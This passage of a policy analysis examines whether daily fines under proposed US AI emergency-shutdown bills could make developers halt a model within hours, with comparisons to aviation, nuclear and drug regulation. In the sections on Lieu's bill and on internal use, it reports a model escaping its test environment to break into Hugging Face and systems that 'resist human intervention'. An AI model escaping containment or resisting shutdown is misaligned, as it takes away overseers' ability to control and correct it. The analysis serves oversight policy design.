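| FRONTIER Act, July text | Up to $10 million | 7% | 730% | $450 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | Up to $20 million | 15% | 1,460% | $900 million |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million | 0.7% | 73% | At least $45 million |

The fixed sums in the American bills are largest relative to revenue for small developers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained one large model would face the same $10 million maximum as the richest firm in the industry. For Alphabet, $10 million would have been about 1% of daily revenue in 2024. The EU's percentage-based penalty exceeds the FRONTIER Act's sum once a firm's annual revenue passes $73 billion, and the Kill Switch Act's once it passes $146 billion.

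Profit from the halted model is a better benchmark for these penalties than total revenue. Suppose one model brings in 40% of the $50 billion developer's revenue, and half of that is profit the firm would lose by switching it off. The model then makes a profit of $27.4 million a day, or $1.23 billion over 45 days. Even if the developer were certain to pay every maximum penalty, it would be better off keeping the model running, by $783 million under the FRONTIER Act and $333 million under the Kill Switch Act. If the developer is certain to pay $10 million a day, delay is unprofitable only when the model's annual profit is below $3.65 billion. If the chance of paying is one in three, that threshold falls to about $1.2 billion.

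This calculation leaves out four other reasons to obey: the prison sentences, the injunction, the customers who might leave a firm that defied its government, and the possibility that a judge would count several violations a day. But the daily penalties alone would not be enough to stop a leading developer's most profitable model. If the developer had a one-in-three chance of having to pay, Congress would have to allow penalties of about $82 million a day to outweigh the gain in the example.

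### Arguments over the emergency powers

Lieu bases his case for the bill on what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident" involving one of its systems. In a statement from his office, he said that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". He told Roll Call that the law was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). This is a good argument for requiring a working shutdown mechanism. It is a weaker argument for a large daily fine, because a firm that had lost control of its own system would usually want to stop it too, and the fine matters when the firm and the government disagree about the danger.

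Jacobs defended the emergency power in the SAFE AI Act by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have stressed its independent verifiers, private organisations licensed to check developers' safety work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, said that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than perfect rules that never change. Verifiers might also give the Secretary better evidence for an emergency order, though the July text would not require the Secretary to consult them.

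*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second objection matters for the daily penalty because the government may rarely collect it for a company's internal use of a banned model unless employees can safely report that use.

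Another dispute is over how severe a risk must be before the government can act. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics called the draft autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 people is open to the same complaint, because its emergency power would not cover a model that endangered 40 people.

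The complaint is partly fair. Any emergency power needs a threshold, and a low one would let officials shut down products over ordinary accidents. But section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued for that reason outside section 8, as the June directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 arguably was, would be unenforceable. Officials could still use their other powers against smaller risks, as long as they did not rely on imminent catastrophic risk as the reason.

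Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argued in November that proposals from California and Congress assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, but don't settle what evidence counts or whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by listing incidents and imposing a duty to maintain a shutdown capability. The FRONTIER Act quantifies the harm but not its likelihood. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and present or impending, which a Secretary and a developer could interpret very differently.

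That vagueness affects both the penalty a developer expects for defying an order and the loss it expects from obeying one. A developer that honestly thinks the risk is remote may expect a judge to agree, and so may expect to pay much less than the $10 million maximum. If the developer in the example above obeys a mistaken order, it loses $1.23 billion in 45 days, and section 8 provides no compensation.

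## Can a daily penalty stop an AI system that must be halted within hours?

A daily penalty can add to the pressure on a developer to halt a model within hours, but it can't make a shutdown happen faster than the developer has prepared for. It also does little to stop the use of released copies or hidden internal use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have stopped dangerous machines within days of a warning by banning further use, without relying on a daily penalty.

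### A day is a long time

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-copying program, infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. An AI system that attacked networks at that speed would do its damage within the first hour of a daily penalty.

Charging by the day also weakens the pressure to comply sooner within each day. Under the FRONTIER Act, one of the House bills, a developer that runs a model ten minutes past a noon deadline faces the same $10 million maximum as one that runs it until midnight. A judge might impose a smaller penalty for ten minutes, but the developer cannot count on that when it decides how many engineers to call in.

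A firm can also fail to stop a system that it badly wants to stop, so a tested shutdown procedure matters more in the first hour than any penalty. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending millions of unintended share orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, equal to 23 days of penalties at the highest rate in the AI Kill Switch Act, the other House bill. Despite that incentive to hurry, Knight's staff couldn't find the fault, and one attempted fix made the losses worse.

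### Released weights cannot be recalled

A daily penalty depends on the firm being able to end it by obeying. A developer loses that ability once it releases a model's weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own computers. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Meta could ask websites to remove the files, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already made.

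If a court kept charging Meta by the day in such a case, it would be punishing a past act. The objection therefore holds for weights that are already public, but an order can still stop a developer from hosting the files, updating them or releasing a stronger version. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, an order also binds anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert" with the developer. That could cover a website that distributes the weights for the developer, but probably not a stranger who downloaded them last month.

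A check before release would do more than a daily penalty. The bill already gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

### Use inside the company

Few people outside an AI company can tell whether its researchers are still using a banned model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models were involved in a cyber incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a model escaping its test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face could have reported that attack, but if a model never leaves its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it.

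This lowers *p*, the chance in the delay model that the firm pays. If a developer expects a 5% chance that anybody will discover its internal use, a maximum penalty of $10 million a day has an expected cost of at most $500,000 a day.

The Kill Switch Act would barely reach internal use. The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published covers firms that make a system available to others, so it probably doesn't cover a model used only by its developer. It also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test but ended on another company's servers. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but section 8 gives the government no power to inspect for it.

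### A close race

An emergency order normally halts one developer and leaves its competitors free to continue. The halted developer may think that a few weeks' lead will decide who wins the market. If it values a 30-day lead at $3 billion, each day of delay costs it $100 million, five times the highest daily penalty allowed by the House bills.

Companies' internal use of AI makes this worse. In its June 2026 policy blueprint, which Khan (2026) reproduces and annotates in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI wrote that it saw early signs of AI speeding up AI development and expected this to increase competitive pressure. If so, the use that is most valuable in a race is also the hardest for outsiders to see.

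Anthropic's quick shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't settle the question, because the company expected to restore them. Congress could raise the daily penalty, but nobody can predict how much a firm will think a lead over its competitors is worth. A prison sentence avoids this problem because an executive can't pass it on to shareholders or make up for it by beating competitors.

### What counts as halted

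A model may run on the developer's servers, on rented cloud machines and inside customers' products, and the copy in each place may have been modified. The FRONTIER Act's rule on modified and derived models addresses part of this problem. But if a tenth of a new model's training data came from the halted model's outputs, the developer would not know whether the new model had been trained "in substantial part" on them.

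The Kill Switch Act sets out more concrete shutdown steps. A firm would also have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, so deleting the model would break the law. An order can be harder to follow when it restricts only some users. After the June order about foreign nationals, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

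Khan warns that there is no agreed way to measure "loss of control", which the Kill Switch Act uses as a trigger. She notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents firms must report. An order can remove much of the doubt about what to do by naming the model and the steps to take, but the firm can still dispute whether the government had grounds to issue it.

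Customers' reliance on a model can also make it harder to halt quickly. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported concern about businesses that depend on a model the government might shut down. Under the Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. These provisions are sensible for a hospital, but they give the developer a reason to keep some access open for longer.

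### What a daily penalty can still do

Defenders of daily penalties can reply that the threat makes firms comply before any money is due. The delay model supports this, since a firm with no grace period should obey at once if it obeys at all. Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped under threat, though not of a daily penalty.

A penalty also gives a board a reason to pay for shutdown capability. Suppose directors see a 5% chance each year of an emergency order, and their engineers would need five days to comply. At $20 million a day, a shutdown system that allowed a same-day halt would avoid up to $100 million in penalties, so it is worth up to $5 million a year, a modest budget for a large developer. A direct duty to maintain such a system, as in the Kill Switch Act, is a much stronger incentive, because a firm without one could owe up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year, even if no emergency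 ever happened. Lieu's office says no current law imposes this duty.

Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued in the same announcement that firms able to shut down their systems will release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, boards have a commercial reason to build that ability anyway. Knight also had strong commercial reasons to do so, but it wasn't ready.

The most persuasive argument for a daily penalty is that it suits violations that can last for days after the first halt. A developer may close its website within hours but leave a cloud partner's copy running, restore access for favoured customers or let its researchers keep using the model. By then the firm has already lost most of the model's revenue, so it gains less from leaving the last part running, and a given penalty more easily exceeds that gain.

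### Tools that act faster

| Tool | Case | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding aircraft | MD-11 cargo planes, 2025 | Order 4 days after the crash, binding on receipt |
| Ordering a software fix | Airbus A320 family, 2025 | Nearly all aircraft fixed in 3 days |
| Immediately effective nuclear order | Peach Bottom, 1987 | 36 hours allowed, a week after the tip |
| Drug recall | Contaminated steroid injections, 2012 | 8 days from the first alert |
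| Duty on internet providers | X in Brazil, 2024 | About a day |
| Refusal by payment firms | Pornhub, 2020 | 4 days |
| Personal criminal liability | Telegram, 2024 | 30 days to a change of policy |

On 4 November 2025 an engine came off a UPS cargo plane as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 14 people. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s three days later (Firstpost, 2025), and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned further MD-11 flights the next day. *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (Duster, 2025) also describes the carriers acting first. The ban therefore mainly made a voluntary halt compulsory and extended it to other operators.

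The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) sets out an order that the agency sent directly to every known US owner and operator, binding each of them on receipt. It barred 109 American aircraft from flying until each had been inspected and repaired by an approved method. The FAA issued the order before it knew why an engine had come off. It later replaced the order with one that also covered related aircraft types, much as an AI order might extend to derived models.

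The A320 case is closer to withdrawing a bad model update. The problem appeared on a JetBlue flight on 30 October 2025, and EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, traced it to a software update in an onboard computer. Airbus (2025) warned on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data, and EASA issued an emergency directive the same day. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software fix essentially reversed the update and took a few hours at most per aircraft, although some older planes needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed modification. The airlines could act quickly because an earlier version existed and mechanics knew how to install it. But the order came 29 days after the JetBlue flight, so finding the cause took far longer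 than fixing it.

Nuclear regulators can halt a reactor without using fines. On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The commission kept the plant closed for two years (Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). It proposed fines of $1.25 million on the company and $500 to $1,000 on 33 operators only about 16 months after the shutdown (Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*).

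An aircraft needs a certificate to fly and a reactor needs a licence to run, so regulators can stop either one by withdrawing permission. Both are also hard to operate secretly. American AI developers need no federal licence, and a model can run in a data centre without anyone outside noticing. These are the main reasons to doubt that an order to halt an AI system would work as quickly as one to ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor, however large the penalty.

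A recall can come too late, as it did in a 2012 US drug case. That September, doctors in Tennessee linked a fungal infection to steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy. The pharmacy recalled three batches eight days after the first alert and stopped production a week after that. By then about 14,000 patients had received the injections, and more than 60 died. No recall could retrieve those doses, just as none could retrieve an AI model's weights after their release. US law gave the Food and Drug Administration no general power to order a drug recall, so the agency would have needed a court to seize the stock if the pharmacy had refused.

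Orders to third parties can work even when the firm refuses to comply. Internet providers carried out the Brazilian Supreme Court's order to block X, and users began to lose access within about a day. Payment firms can have a similar effect without an order. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub on 10 December 2020, after a newspaper column about videos of abuse, and four days later the site removed all videos from unverified users.

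A cloud company that hosts a banned model earns only a hosting fee from it, so its gain from each day of delay, *g*, is far lower than the developer's. A penalty too small to make the developer comply may well be enough for the host. The FRONTIER Act's rule about people who act in concert with the developer would let the government penalise the host, if it sent the host a copy of the order. This approach fails against a developer that owns its data centres.

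Personal criminal liability works more slowly without a specific order. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, on 24 August 2024. On 23 September he announced that the service would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. The threat of prison probably worked within hours on Anthropic because its executives also had a letter naming the two models.

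### Designing a penalty for hours

The charge should run by the hour, so that a firm that misses its deadline still gains by finishing sooner. It could start at $100,000 for the first hour and double every hour until it reaches $3.2 million in the sixth, then stay there. The total would be $6.3 million after six hours and $63.9 million after a day. For the developer in the earlier example, whose model makes a profit of about $1.14 million an hour, the hourly charge would exceed the hourly profit from the fifth hour. Capping the hourly rate addresses the appeals court's objection to Twitter's fine. The order should also allow a few hours without charge for a safe shutdown, since haste made things worse at Knight.

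Tying the rate to worldwide turnover would avoid the lopsided effect of the bills' fixed sums, but the EU's 5% is too low. In the example, even a penalty that is certain to be paid would need to be 20% of daily turnover just to equal the profit from the model. Turnover is a poor measure for a developer that sells little and uses its best model internally, so the law could use spending on AI development where that is higher. The FRONTIER Act already counts such spending in determining which developers are large.

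The total penalty should not have a low cap, because a firm would then know the most it could pay for defying the order permanently. Lawmakers who worry about debts growing too large can instead limit the hourly rate and require a judge to review the penalty after, say, 30 days.

Every order needs a compliance test that an engineer can follow at any hour. The order should name the models and the places where they run, and require the firm to end all outside access, stop internal use except by named staff, secure the weights and tell hosts to do the same. Ordering a complete halt first and discussing exceptions afterwards is safer, since a partial restriction takes longer to build and check. The FRONTIER Act would usefully require each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

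Officials should verify the halt within a day, because an unchecked order has a low *p* and an honest firm needs to know when the charge has stopped. They can test public access in minutes by sending requests. To check internal use, they need logs, cloud bills and inspectors with access to the building, and a host's records are more trustworthy than the developer's. The Kill Switch Act would require a check but sets no deadline. If the check confirms the firm's report, the charge should end as of the hour the firm reported the halt, so that the firm doesn't pay for the inspectors' delay.

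Quick review limits the cost of a mistaken order. The NRC considers whether an order should bind at once separately from whether it is right. Under the rule on eCFR, a licensee can ask a hearing officer to set aside an order's immediate effect because it lacks "adequate evidence", and the full hearing follows. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) clarified that the licensee has to bring evidence first, but the agency's staff must persuade the officer. The FRONTIER Act uses the same standard of evidence, but most court challenges would have to wait for a final order. If a judge could decide within five days whether the order should bind at once, the developer in the example would lose $137 million to a mistaken order, compared with $1.23 billion over 45 days.

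A refund if the order is overturned would also make it fairer to charge the penalty while the case continues. US courts already treat civil contempt similarly. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court explained that a party loses its right to a civil contempt remedy if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly issued, although a criminal conviction for disobeying the injunction can stand.

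But a refund would favor a developer that defied a mistaken order, which would get its money back and keep its profits, over one that obeyed and got nothing for its losses. Congress could reduce that advantage by refunding only the penalties that accrued from the day the firm asked a judge for a stay, or by compensating firms that halted at once under an order that a court later overturned. Compensation would be expensive and might make officials hesitate in a real emergency. The partial refund would cost less and would encourage a firm with a good case to go to court in the first hours.
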